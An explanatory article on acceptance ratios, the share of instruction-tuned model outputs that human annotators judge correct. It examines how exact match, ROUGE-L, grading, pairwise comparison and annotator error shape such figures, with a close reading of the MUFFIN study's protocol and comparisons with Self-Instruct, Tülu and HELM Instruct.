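# Acceptance ratios: how people judge whether an instruction-tuned language model has answered correctly

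## What an acceptance ratio is

An acceptance ratio is the share of a language model's outputs that people judge to be correct responses to the instructions it was given. If annotators read 200 outputs and accept 90, the ratio is 45%. Researchers use the measure mainly for instruction-tuned models, which answer almost any kind of request in free text. They use it when no program can reliably tell a right output from a wrong one. How informative the ratio is depends on the conditions under which the annotators judged the outputs.

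### Instruction tuning and the scoring problem

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so a model that has had only this training continues whatever text it receives. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another, because quiz questions usually come in lists, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to later stages of training, points out. Instruction tuning is further training that makes the model answer instead. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) defined it in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* as finetuning on "a collection of datasets described via instructions". They tuned a model on more than 60 such datasets and tested it on types of task left out of the training, where it beat the larger, untuned GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Developers now usually add preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but the basic difference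 between base and tuned models remains. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) compares two versions of one small model and shows that the base version treats an instruction as text to complete, while the tuned version responds to it.

Researchers test such a model on a set of instances. Each instance is a test case made up of an instruction and, where the task needs one, an input text. Many datasets also store a reference answer, an output that the dataset's makers regard as correct. The cheapest way to score a model is to compare its output with that answer automatically.

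The strictest comparison is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it equals a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) describes scoring as deciding whether the model's output belongs to the question's set of correct outputs. Comparing strings works when that set has one member, but in ordinary language it usually has too many to list in advance, because people can phrase the same point in many ways.

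*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about what the city of Beijing was previously known as. The dataset lists "Peking", so exact match rejects a model's answer of "Jicheng", which is also correct. Exact match also rejects a right answer wrapped in a sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" when the reference is "1995". It does the same when a date is written in a different order, an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), or when "the FBI" is written for "Federal Bureau of Investigation", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026).

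Because of these misses, exact match gave InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model that is now obsolete, an accuracy of 12.6% on 301 questions. When Kamalloo and colleagues had two people judge the answers, with a third to break ties, the figure was 71.4%. The ranking of the models also changed, as the system that led under exact match fell behind a version of InstructGPT that had been shown some worked examples. A reader therefore couldn't correct the exact-match scores by adding the same amount to each.

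Word overlap is more forgiving, but it can give credit to wrong answers as well as mark down right ones. The usual measure is ROUGE-L, which Lin devised for summaries in *ROUGE* (2004). It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, precision is its length divided by the length of the output, and ROUGE-L combines the two. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the output "police kill the gunman" shares three words of four and scores 0.75. The output "the gunman kill police" still scores 0.5, even though it swaps the killer and the victim.

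Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, found a worse example in a real benchmark. One task asks how two sentences relate, and its possible answers include "B entails A" and "B contradicts A". These labels have opposite meanings but share two of their three words, so a model that picked the wrong one every time would average 0.66 on the task.

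ROUGE-L is still useful despite this. In the same study, its rankings of pairs of outputs matched people's 90% of the time on short-answer English tasks, ties included. On long-answer tasks they matched only 48% of the time, largely because a good title or paraphrase may share few words with the one stored in the dataset.

Many evaluations now use a second language model to judge answers. Chandak and colleagues compared this method with human grading, which people still use to check whether an automatic score is reliable. They found that the method works very well when the judging model only has to check an answer against a reference, and much less well when it has to decide correctness unaided.

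### Three kinds of human judgement

*Large Language Model Instruction Following*, a survey by Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), describes the acceptance ratio as based on a single step, in which a person reads the instruction and the output and decides whether the output is acceptable. The ratio is the number of accepted outputs divided by the number judged, for one model on one set of instances. The survey rates human evaluation as more accurate than automatic metrics because a reader can weigh the many explicit and implicit constraints in instructions, which a string comparison cannot do. It also describes human evaluation as expensive, slow, impossible to reproduce and highly variable between evaluators, which is why most studies judge only a small part of a benchmark.

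There are two alternatives to an acceptance ratio. The first is a graded rating, in which the annotator places each output on a scale. *Self-Instruct* (2022), a study of models trained on machine-written instructions, used four grades. *REFINE-AF* (2025), which reused the scale, describes A as valid and satisfactory, B as acceptable with minor errors or imperfections, C as relevant but with significant errors, and D as irrelevant or completely invalid. Grades keep information that a yes-or-no verdict loses. For example, the sample rating sheet in *Self-Instruct* shows a B for an output that completes the quotation "two things are infinite" with "the universe and human stupidity" but omits the second half of the joke.

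The grade doesn't show whether that output is correct. A reader can turn grades into an acceptance ratio by counting A and B as accepted, or A alone, and the two cut-offs may give very different numbers. Averages are even harder to interpret. Doostmohammadi and colleagues had annotators rate correctness from 1 to 3 and reported the scores rescaled to 0–100. A mean of 50 on such a scale could come from a model that is right half the time and badly wrong the other half, or from one whose answers are all partly correct.

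In the third kind, pairwise comparison, a judge sees two outputs for the same instance and chooses the better one, often with a tie allowed. This method is good at detecting small differences. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), which used language models as judges, found win rates of 55–65% between outputs that scored almost the same on a 0-to-10 scale. This is partly because judges differ in what they mean by a 7, which doesn't matter when they only have to choose. The same paper cites evidence that pairwise judges are more easily swayed by style.

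A pairwise comparison shows which of two models' outputs people prefer, but not how often either model is correct. *MUFFIN* (2023), which introduced a dataset for instruction tuning, reports both pairwise comparisons and acceptance ratios for the same models. On T0-Eval, a set of classification tasks, annotators preferred the output of the MUFFIN-tuned model in 11% of cases and that of a model tuned on the *Self-Instruct* data in 10%, and called the remaining 79% ties. That result could come from two excellent models or two very poor ones. The acceptance ratios, 45.0% and 45.5%, show that annotators judged both models correct on fewer than half of the instances.

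Acceptance ratios and pairwise preferences cannot be converted into each other. If annotators preferred an output only when it was correct and the other was not, wins minus losses would equal the difference between the two acceptance ratios. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the *MUFFIN* model's acceptance ratio was 10.5 points above that of a model tuned on another dataset, Unnatural Instructions, but its margin in the pairwise comparison was 32.5 points. Sampling may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The annotators seem to have also preferred one output to the other when both were right or both were wrong.

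Of the three, only the acceptance ratio directly gives an absolute share of correct outputs. However, it is coarse and depends heavily on how strict each annotator is.

### What the designer of an evaluation has to settle

Four choices affect that bar most. The first is blinding, which means annotators do not know which model produced an output, so a model's reputation cannot make them more lenient. Kamalloo and colleagues also hid whether an answer came from a model or was one of the dataset's own references.

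The annotator may or may not see the reference answer. Seeing it helps someone who does not know the subject catch a fluently written mistake, but it may also lead that person to reject a good output because it differs from the reference, as exact match does with "Jicheng".

Strictness is about whether an output must meet the instruction's explicit requirements, such as a length limit or an output format. Suppose an instruction forbids outputs longer than five tokens and the model gives the right answer in twelve. A strict annotator rejects the output because it is too long, while a lenient one accepts it because the answer is right, so their acceptance ratios measure different things.

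Finally, evaluators choose how many outputs to judge and how many annotators to assign to each. A small sample leaves the ratio uncertain even if every verdict is sound, and a single annotator's habits directly affect the result. *MUFFIN*, for example, used 200 instances per benchmark, with blind annotation, no reference answer and a strict criterion.

### How wrong verdicts move the ratio

Annotators make two kinds of mistake. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct outputs that they reject, and the false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of incorrect outputs that they accept. If *p* is the true share of correct outputs, then on average

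observed acceptance = (1 − *r*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The first term counts the correct outputs that annotators accept, and the second counts the incorrect ones they accept. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are correct, with *r* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.3. The annotators accept 36 of the correct outputs and 18 of the 60 incorrect ones. The observed acceptance ratio is therefore 54%, which is 14 percentage points higher than the share of outputs that are correct.

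With the same error rates, other models would fare differently:

| True share correct | Observed acceptance | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 42% | +22 points |
| 40% | 54% | +14 points |
| 75% | 75% | none |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these two error rates in an example where language models give the verdicts, but the algebra is the same for people. The errors cancel where *p* = *f* / (*f* + *r*), which is 75% in this case. Weak models look better than they are because more of their outputs are incorrect and can be accepted by mistake, while strong models look worse than they are. The gap between models also shrinks, from 70 points to 42 between the first and last rows.

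All this assumes that annotators err at the same rates for every model. If they don't, two equally accurate models can have different acceptance ratios. Suppose two models are each right half the time, with *r* = 0.1 for both, but annotators accept 30% of one model's incorrect outputs and 10% of the other's. The observed ratios are then 60% and 50%. This could happen because annotators know the models' names, or because one model's mistakes sound more authoritative. Blinding doesn't help with the second cause.

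Anyone who knows *f* and *r* can run the formula backwards:

*p* = (observed acceptance − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the validation study had only 32 uninfected people from whom to estimate the false positive rate. The estimator is undefined when *f* = 1 − *r*, that is, when annotators accept correct and incorrect outputs equally often.

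Estimating *f* and *r* requires a set of outputs already known to be correct or incorrect. Lee and colleagues label theirs using human verdicts, which they treat as the truth. When the human verdicts are themselves in doubt, the labels have to come from a more reliable source, such as an expert with an answer key or a program that can check the output.

### Agreement between annotators

Lacking such a standard, most studies fall back on asking whether two annotators give the same verdict. Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which they do. Some of it would arise even if both were guessing, and Cohen's kappa (κ) takes that part out:

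κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians each label 20 fetal heart traces as abnormal or normal. They agree on 17, so raw agreement is 0.85. One labels 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and both would say "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69, which means the obstetricians disagree about 31% as often as they would by chance.

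Annotators judging model outputs can reach a similar level of agreement. Kamalloo and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, a raw agreement of 86.4%, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.728 (in a closely related version, Fleiss' kappa). Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when annotators accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. Neither statistic measures *f* or *r*, because two annotators who believe the same plausible falsehood count as agreeing.

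## The MUFFIN study and its protocol

*MUFFIN*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, contains one of the most complete short descriptions of how to measure an acceptance ratio. Its dataset pairs each input text with many different instructions, on the theory that a model trained this way has to use the instruction. Most earlier training datasets either pair one instruction with many input texts or collect instructions that need no separate input.

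The dataset has about 68,000 instances, most of them machine-made. ChatGPT listed features of each text, such as its length or topic, and wrote instructions based on them. GPT-4 also matched existing human-written instructions to new texts, and ChatGPT supplied the outputs. The researchers then tuned the same base models on MUFFIN and on rival datasets, so that differences in the results would come from the training data. The main base model was T5, an older Google model, in versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Models tuned on MUFFIN got higher automatic scores than their rivals on three of four benchmarks, and the researchers used human evaluation to check that result.

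### The four benchmarks

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022, *Super-NaturalInstructions*) built the first benchmark, SuperNI-Test, from 119 English tasks they kept out of the training data, with at most 100 instances per task. Some tasks require a label and others require free text, such as a rewritten question. One instance from the wider collection contains the sentences "Drink more wine when you feel thirsty" and "Drink more water when you feel thirsty". The model must answer "first" or "second" to indicate which makes less sense.

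The exam questions in MMLU have four options each and cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). The developers of T0, an early instruction-tuned model, held back the classification tasks in T0-Eval from its training.

The fourth benchmark is BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its makers selected 23 tasks on which no language model of the time had beaten the average human rater. It has 6,511 questions, all either multiple-choice or suitable for exact-match grading.

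A random sample of 200 instances covers the more varied benchmarks thinly. It provides three or four questions per subject in MMLU, and in SuperNI-Test it would miss about 22 of the 119 tasks on average. The sample can support an overall ratio for each benchmark, but not a claim about any particular kind of task.

### Who judged the outputs

Five graduate-level volunteers each judged the outputs of one or two unnamed models. They saw the instruction, the input and the output, but no reference answer. The strict criterion comes from a footnote, which gives length limits as an example.

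The study compared the MUFFIN-tuned model with eight baselines, for a total of nine models and 7,200 outputs. Five volunteers judged at most two models each, which allows at most ten assignments. At least eight of the nine models therefore had only one judge, and a volunteer with two models read 1,600 outputs. When different volunteers judged two models, the gap between the models' acceptance ratios also reflects any difference in the volunteers' standards.

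*MUFFIN* used a different procedure for a smaller task, checking the quality of its training data. According to the project page, two graduate students in language processing each examined the same 200 instances in stages. They first saw only the instruction and judged whether it described a valid task. They then saw the input and judged whether the instruction suited it, and finally they assessed the output. Their answers show whether an instance failed because the task made no sense or because the output was wrong.

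The evaluation gave each model output a single verdict, which doesn't distinguish between these causes. If a benchmark question is faulty, every model that attempts it may be marked down. This probably does little harm to the ranking, since all the models face the same questions, but it makes the absolute percentages harder to interpret.

### The acceptance ratios

Averaged over the four benchmarks, the volunteers accepted 41.8% of the MUFFIN-tuned model's outputs. The best baseline on average was the model tuned on the *Self-Instruct* data, at 34.4%. With 200 instances per benchmark, these percentages convert into counts:

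| Benchmarks | MUFFIN-tuned model | *Self-Instruct*-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T0-Eval | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 91 of 200 (45.5%) |
| The other three combined | 244 of 600 (40.7%) | 184 of 600 (30.7%) |
| All four | 334 of 800 (41.8%) | 275 of 800 (34.4%) |

The whole advantage comes from SuperNI-Test, MMLU and BBH, where the gap between the two models averages 10 points. On T0-Eval they differ by one verdict. The MUFFIN-tuned model beat all eight baselines on each of the other three benchmarks.

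The overall gap of 59 outputs is probably too large to come from the choice of instances alone, but the choice of volunteers could explain part of it. If one volunteer accepted 3 more outputs in every 100 than another, that would account for 24 of the 59.

Even the best of these models failed on more than half of the instances. The models are long obsolete, so the figures are now useful only for studying the protocol.

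### The pairwise comparison

The second step was a blind pairwise comparison, with ties allowed, between the MUFFIN-tuned model and each of three others on all four benchmarks. Two of the others were trained on machine-written datasets, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, and the third on the human-written SuperNI training set.

The MUFFIN-tuned model won 11 of the 12 comparisons. It won all eight against the models trained on machine-written data and three of the four against the SuperNI-trained model. The SuperNI-trained model is a demanding comparison because its training tasks come from the same collection as SuperNI-Test.

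Counting wins overstates how consistent the result is, though. The narrowest win, over the *Self-Instruct*-tuned model on T0-Eval, was by 22 preferences to 20. Annotators also accepted one more output from the *Self-Instruct*-tuned model than from its competitor, so they probably could not tell which model was better.

The pairwise step makes up for one weakness of the first step. The same person judges both outputs with the same strictness, so a lenient judge can't raise one model's score without raising the other's. This makes it more believable that the MUFFIN-tuned model was better on the other three benchmarks.

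### Acceptance compared with exact match

*MUFFIN* also scored its models by exact match on MMLU, T0-Eval, BBH and the classification part of SuperNI-Test. It used ROUGE-L for SuperNI-Test's free-text tasks. The acceptance ratio has the advantage of covering both kinds of task with one measure.

Exact-match scoring usually allows small differences between the output and the reference. A typical script, *exact match* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts both into lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and then checks whether the two strings are equal. An output of "(B)" therefore matches a reference of "B", but "(B) commitment" does not, even though it names the right option.

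The clean-up can also mark a wrong answer as correct. The script removes the letter "A" as an article, so a reference of "A" becomes an empty string, and a model that outputs nothing gets credit. Scripts vary in such details, and the one that produced *MUFFIN*'s scores may not have this flaw, but all of them depend on the output having the expected form.

The clearest example is Alpaca-GPT4, a baseline tuned on answers written by GPT-4. Its exact-match score on MMLU was 0.00 at both T5 sizes. Choosing one of the four letters at random would score about 25%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the result. The model must have almost never produced an answer in the same form as the reference, perhaps because it had learned from its training data to reply in sentences.

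The original way of scoring MMLU avoids this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and took the most probable letter as its choice. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so every question gets one of the four options, and a model with no relevant knowledge scores about 25%.

Wang and colleagues note that T0's developers also ranked the possible answers in this way on classification tasks. Wang's group chose free generation for their benchmark because they considered it more realistic. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore differ by 25 points or more only because one method requires the model to get the format right and the other doesn't.

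The human volunteers were in between, accepting 11.0% of Alpaca-GPT4's outputs on MMLU (22 of 200). They evidently recognised some right answers that exact match had missed. But 11% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which needs a separate explanation.

### Could the volunteers tell which answers were right?

Perhaps the volunteers didn't know the answers. Without a reference, someone judging an exam question has to solve it first. This is usually feasible on SuperNI-Test, because Wang and colleagues had reviewers check that an average speaker of the language could do each task from its instructions. MMLU is much harder, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that crowd workers without specialist training got only 34.5% of its questions right. Their estimate of 89.8% for experts assumes a strong candidate in each of the 57 subjects, and no one person is strong in all of them.

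A simple calculation shows what this does to an acceptance ratio. Suppose a volunteer works out an answer to each question and accepts an output only if it agrees. Suppose also that the model always names one of the four options, and that the volunteer's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong ones. If the volunteer answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, the false rejection rate is 1 − *a* and the false acceptance rate is (1 − *a*)/3. The expected acceptance ratios are then:

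| Volunteer's own accuracy | Model right on 25% | Model right on 40% | Model right on 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34.5% (crowd workers) | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| 60% | 25% | 32% | 41% |
| 89.8% (estimated experts) | 25% | 38% | 55% |

To a judge at the crowd workers' level, a model that is right 60% of the time looks barely better than one that guesses. The graduate-level volunteers were probably well above that level, at least in their own fields, and may have looked some answers up. Real judges also read the model's output before deciding, and a confident wrong answer may persuade them, which would raise the false acceptance rate. Even so, the MMLU ratios in *MUFFIN* probably understate the true differences between models.

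The first column of the table applies to Alpaca-GPT4. A model that guesses gets 25% however much the volunteer knows, because the volunteer's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancel out. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain a ratio of 11%. More likely, many of the outputs didn't choose an option, or they chose one but ignored the required format, so the volunteer rejected them under the strict criterion.

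The published ratio can't distinguish these causes, because each volunteer recorded one verdict that covered both content and form. The difference matters because a model that never commits to an answer is useless for the task, while one that gives the right option with an unwanted explanation needs only a small repair. A second question per output, asking whether the content was right apart from any broken requirement, would have separated these cases with little extra work.

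The strict criterion may also have helped the MUFFIN-tuned model. Some of its training instructions were based on features such as the length of a text, so it had probably been trained on more explicit requirements than some of the other models. This advantage is fair because the study set out to measure instruction following, but the 7.4-point lead might shrink under a lenient criterion concerned mostly with correct content.

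### What the paper leaves out

Neither the paper nor the *MUFFIN* project page reports how far annotators agreed on the models' outputs. For most of the models, agreement could not be measured because only one annotator judged nearly every output. A second volunteer judging even 50 outputs per model would have given some idea of how much the ratios depended on the annotator. The paper and project page also give no confidence intervals, although readers can calculate approximate ones from the counts.

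More surprisingly, the paper omits the size of the model whose outputs the volunteers read. The automatic scores suggest it was the 3-billion-parameter version. On T0-Eval, the MUFFIN-tuned T5 model scored 44.45% by exact match at that size and 57.74% at 11 billion parameters, while the acceptance ratio was 45.0%. On classification tasks with fixed labels, human judges should accept nearly every answer that matches the reference, plus a few worded differently, so the acceptance ratio should be close to the exact-match score.

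If the volunteers were reading the larger version's outputs, they must have rejected more than a fifth of the ones that matched the reference. Unusually hard instances among the 200 sampled are unlikely to explain the shortfall of nearly 13 points, which is more than three times the standard error. People working without an answer key could have rejected that many, and the other benchmarks don't show which version they read. It was more likely the smaller version, with a probability of perhaps 80%.

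The answer affects how to read the whole comparison. If it is the smaller version, the volunteers' verdicts are close to exact match on T0-Eval, which would be reassuring about both measures. If it is the larger one, their verdicts are well below exact match on a benchmark where exact match works fairly well, and one would have to suspect a high false rejection rate.

The paper also doesn't explain how volunteers settled borderline cases. A length limit is easy to apply because anyone can count the words. The instance about drinking wine or water is harder to judge. If a model replies "The first statement makes less sense", it has identified the right sentence and used the word "first", as the instruction asks, but it has also added five words that the instruction didn't request. One strict annotator could reasonably accept this reply and another could reject it. If a model answers every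 such question in a full sentence, the choice to accept or reject the extra words could move its acceptance ratio on the task between near zero and the share of its answers that are right.

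## How other studies have designed the judgement

*MUFFIN* asked volunteers for a yes-or-no verdict, gave them no reference answer and had them reject any output that broke an explicit requirement. Other studies differ on each of these points, sometimes with the same test instructions. More recent evaluations of professional work also test whether a model's output is usable as it stands, which is a harder standard to meet than correctness.

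### Grades from the people who wrote the instructions

*Self-Instruct* trained GPT-3 on instructions that GPT-3 itself had written, and tested how well the resulting model handled the kinds of requests ordinary users make. Existing benchmarks consisted mostly of research tasks, especially classification. Some of the paper's authors therefore listed areas where people might use a language model, such as email, entertainment and programming, and wrote 252 new instructions with one instance each. An instance might contain a table, some code or an equation.

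This variety makes the outputs hard to judge. An ordinary crowd worker may be unable to tell whether a program is right, or whether an English sentence correctly expresses a formula of first-order logic. The team gave the job to two of the authors who had written the instructions and knew what they meant by them. The two agreed on how to apply the grades, then rated every output independently. Their spreadsheet showed the instruction, the input, the target answer and a model's response, with the models' names hidden and the responses in random order.

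*Self-Instruct* graded outputs from A to D and counted both A and B as acceptable, so the acceptance ratio depends on the line between B (minor errors) and C (significant errors). In one example of a C, from the sample sheet with the "two things are infinite" quotation, the model began with the right words, "the universe and human stupidity", but then repeated an unrelated sentence about schooling over and over. An evaluator who checked only whether the answer was present would have accepted this output, but it fails on the *Self-Instruct* scale because of the text after the answer.

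The distinction between A and B seems less consistent. "The universe and human stupidity" received a B, while a full sentence stating that both are infinite received an A, although both answers leave out the joke that ends the quotation. Counting A and B together as correct avoids this inconsistency, which would affect a count of A grades alone.

On that broader count, the self-trained GPT-3 came within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT-001, an early OpenAI model trained with human annotations and private user data. The gap is about 13 of the 252 outputs. The self-trained model also did far better than versions of GPT-3 tuned on two public instruction datasets.

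The percentages published in *Self-Instruct* come from only one of its two evaluators, though the other's ratings showed the same trends. That evaluator rated every model, so a strict or lenient habit would have moved all the ratios in the same direction, but the absolute percentages still depend on that person's standards. *MUFFIN* also relied on one person's judgement for most outputs, but different volunteers judged different models.

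The team used the same procedure to find out how much training data the method needs. Human ratings improved until the training set reached about 16,000 instructions, then almost levelled off. ROUGE-L scores on the test tasks of *Super-NaturalInstructions* levelled off after only a few hundred, so a team that tracked only the automatic score would have stopped collecting data too early. The authors suggest that extra data helps more with the new instructions because their generated data differs from typical research tasks.

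One author also checked 200 of the machine-written training instances, judging the instruction, input and output separately. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input suited the instruction in 79%, but the output was "a correct and acceptable response" in only 58%. Training on this data still improved GPT-3 greatly, perhaps because many of the faulty outputs were partly right or at least had the correct format.

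### A verdict on each output, then a choice between two

Yizhong Wang, the first author of *Self-Instruct*, later helped lead *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), a broader comparison of training datasets. The paper introduced Tülu, a family of models made by tuning Meta's LLaMA on a mixture of human-written and GPT-generated data. Its human evaluation combined the 252 *Self-Instruct* instructions with 80 from the test set of Vicuna, another early chatbot.

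In one study, the 18 annotators were all researchers at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington. Each annotator saw a prompt with two outputs, in random order and without the models' names. They first judged whether each output was acceptable, which it was only if it answered the request, had no significant errors and contained no repetitive information. They then judged which output was more helpful, choosing from five options that ran from A being "clearly better" to B being "clearly better", with a tie in the middle.

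The threshold for acceptance is close to the one between B and C in *Self-Instruct*, since both tolerate small errors and reject significant ones. The judges had different information, however. Tülu's annotators had no target answer to consult, but the researchers encouraged them to use Google or any other tool. This is probably closer to how a careful user would check an answer, but it also makes the verdict depend on how much effort an annotator puts into the search.

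The three comparisons each paired Tülu's largest version, with 65 billion parameters, with one other model: ChatGPT, the 7-billion-parameter Tülu, or a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned only on human-written data. Each comparison used 332 instructions, for a total of 996 preferences and 1,992 verdicts on acceptability.

Collecting both kinds of judgement from the same person shows whether a preferred output was also acceptable, and how often annotators preferred one of two outputs when both were acceptable or both were not. The *MUFFIN* study collected the two judgements in separate steps, so readers can only infer this from the totals. The drawback of collecting them together is that annotators never saw an output alone. A mediocre answer may look unacceptable beside a very good one from ChatGPT and passable beside a poor one.

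Acceptability and preference led to different rankings in one case. On a larger set of 805 instructions, GPT-4 as judge preferred the small Tülu's output to that of an older OpenAI model 48.6% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the large model tuned on human-written data. But the human annotators accepted more outputs from the large model. It also did better on benchmarks with fixed answers, scoring 60.4% on MMLU and 60% on grade-school mathematics, against 44.8% and 25% for the small Tülu.

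Wang and colleagues conclude that pairwise judgements by a model can hide deficiencies. They also found a correlation of 0.96, across models of one size, between GPT-4's preferences and the number of different tokens in an output. That supports their explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking about acceptability, because the two rankings differ in the judge and the set of instructions as well as in the question.

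An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, used a similar side-by-side layout but split acceptable outputs into two grades. They tested whether a model can learn to follow instructions by training on responses without their instructions. Three undergraduates rated outputs for the same 805 instructions used in the Tülu study's GPT-4 evaluation. They rated 22,540 outputs from 28 models, or more than 7,500 each if they divided the work evenly.

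Their guidelines call an output "Acceptable (Excellent)" if it effectively addresses the request, and "Acceptable (Sufficient)" if it is appropriate and helpful but "may miss some minor requirements in the request". Sufficient outputs count towards the acceptance ratio here, whereas *MUFFIN*'s strict criterion would exclude any that missed an explicit requirement.

The researchers also tested their models on InFoBench, a benchmark that splits each instruction into individual requirements and measures the share that the model meets. Results for Llama-3.1-8B, with both tuned versions trained on a dataset called Alpaca, show how much the lenient criterion leaves out:

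| Version of the model | Excellent | Sufficient | Requirements met on InFoBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 5% | 0% | 36% |
| Tuned on responses only | 91% | 6% | 69% |
| Tuned on instructions and responses | 97% | 2% | 77% |

The two tuned versions have nearly equal acceptance ratios, 97% and 99%, which leave little room for improvement. On InFoBench they are 8 points apart, and both miss many requirements. The columns aren't directly comparable, because InFoBench uses different and more demanding instructions. Still, the students' verdicts were unlikely to show a difference of that kind, because an output could miss a minor requirement and remain acceptable. The students rejected almost everything the untuned model produced, although it met more than a third of the requirements on InFoBench.

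The ranking of the models also depends on where a reader sets the threshold for an acceptable output. Three of the tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B each had 91% Excellent outputs, but the students found 2%, 3% and 7% of their outputs unacceptable.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

A single verdict combines everything an annotator notices about an output. Doostmohammadi and colleagues instead had three hired evaluators score each output separately for naturalness (grammar and phrasing), relatedness (whether the output addresses the question and follows the required format) and correctness (whether the answer itself is right).

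The evaluators were bilingual in English and Swedish, had some expertise in the field and could consult the reference answers. They judged 15 instances from each of 20 tasks. The researchers took the score that at least two evaluators had given, or the middle score if all three differed.

On the rescaled range from 0 to 100, every model scored 98 or 99 for naturalness but only 32 to 47 for correctness, so a judge who gave any credit for fluent writing would have overrated all of them. Scores for relatedness, or whether a response was the right kind of answer, fell in between, at 65 to 81, and higher relatedness didn't always go with higher correctness. When the researchers trained and tested the models in English, GPT-SW3, a model built mainly for Nordic languages, scored higher than the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 for relatedness (79 against 73) but lower for correctness (35 against 47).

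This partly solves a problem in *MUFFIN*, where readers can't tell from a rejection whether the content or the form was at fault. It doesn't fully separate the two, because relatedness still combines staying on topic with following the format.

*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) had annotators rate each response from 1 to 5 on five criteria: helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to remove the smell from gym shoes. A short answer suggests washing the shoes or using a deodoriser, and a long one gives seven steps with instructions for each. A reader may reasonably prefer either, and separate scores for completeness and conciseness show why.

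*HELM Instruct* uses absolute ratings because relative ones, such as GPT-4's 1162 points on the comparison website Chatbot Arena, don't show how often a model invents facts. The study doesn't directly measure this either, since correctness isn't one of its five criteria. Its scores show how far a model is from the top of each scale, and most models were already close to the top for understandability.

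Zhang and colleagues hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Scale, and collected two annotations per output from each platform. The workers saw the instruction and the response but not the model's name or a reference answer. On Mechanical Turk, a pair of annotations cost $0.76 plus charges. At that price, annotating all the outputs of the four models cost at most about $2,100, which makes crowd work affordable for a much larger evaluation than two authors could do themselves.

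To qualify, Mechanical Turk workers had to do well on 17 examples that the researchers had already rated. The test counted a rating as accurate if it was within one point of the researchers' own. This margin is reasonable when the ratings will be averaged, but too loose for an acceptance ratio. If outputs rated 4 or 5 counted as accepted, a worker could pass the test while giving a 4 to every output the researchers would rate 3, and would then accept outputs that the researchers would reject.

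### The designs side by side

| Study | Annotators | Instances | Scale | Blinding | Reference answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MUFFIN* | Five graduate-level volunteers | 200 from each of four benchmarks | Accept or reject | Yes | No |
| *Self-Instruct* | Two of the paper's authors | 252 | A to D, with A and B acceptable | Yes, in random order | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, on Tülu | 18 researchers and students | 332 | Accept or reject, then a five-way preference | Yes, in random order | No, but annotators could search the web |
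| An and colleagues | Three undergraduates | 805 | Excellent, Sufficient or Not Acceptable, then a preference | Yes, in random order | No |
| Doostmohammadi and colleagues | Three hired evaluators | 300 | 1 to 3 on three criteria | Not stated | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Crowd workers from two platforms | Up to 100 from each of seven sets | 1 to 5 on five criteria | Yes | No |

These studies would judge the earlier example of a length limit differently. An instruction allows five tokens, and the model gives the right answer in twelve. *MUFFIN*'s volunteers should reject the output. The three undergraduates could call it Sufficient and accept it if they considered the limit a minor requirement. In *Self-Instruct* it would get a B or a C, depending on how serious the evaluators thought the excess was, and Tülu's annotators would face the same decision. Doostmohammadi's evaluators could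 give it full marks for correctness but lower marks for relatedness. In *HELM Instruct* it might lose a point for conciseness, although twelve tokens is short by most standards.

### When the output has to be good enough to use

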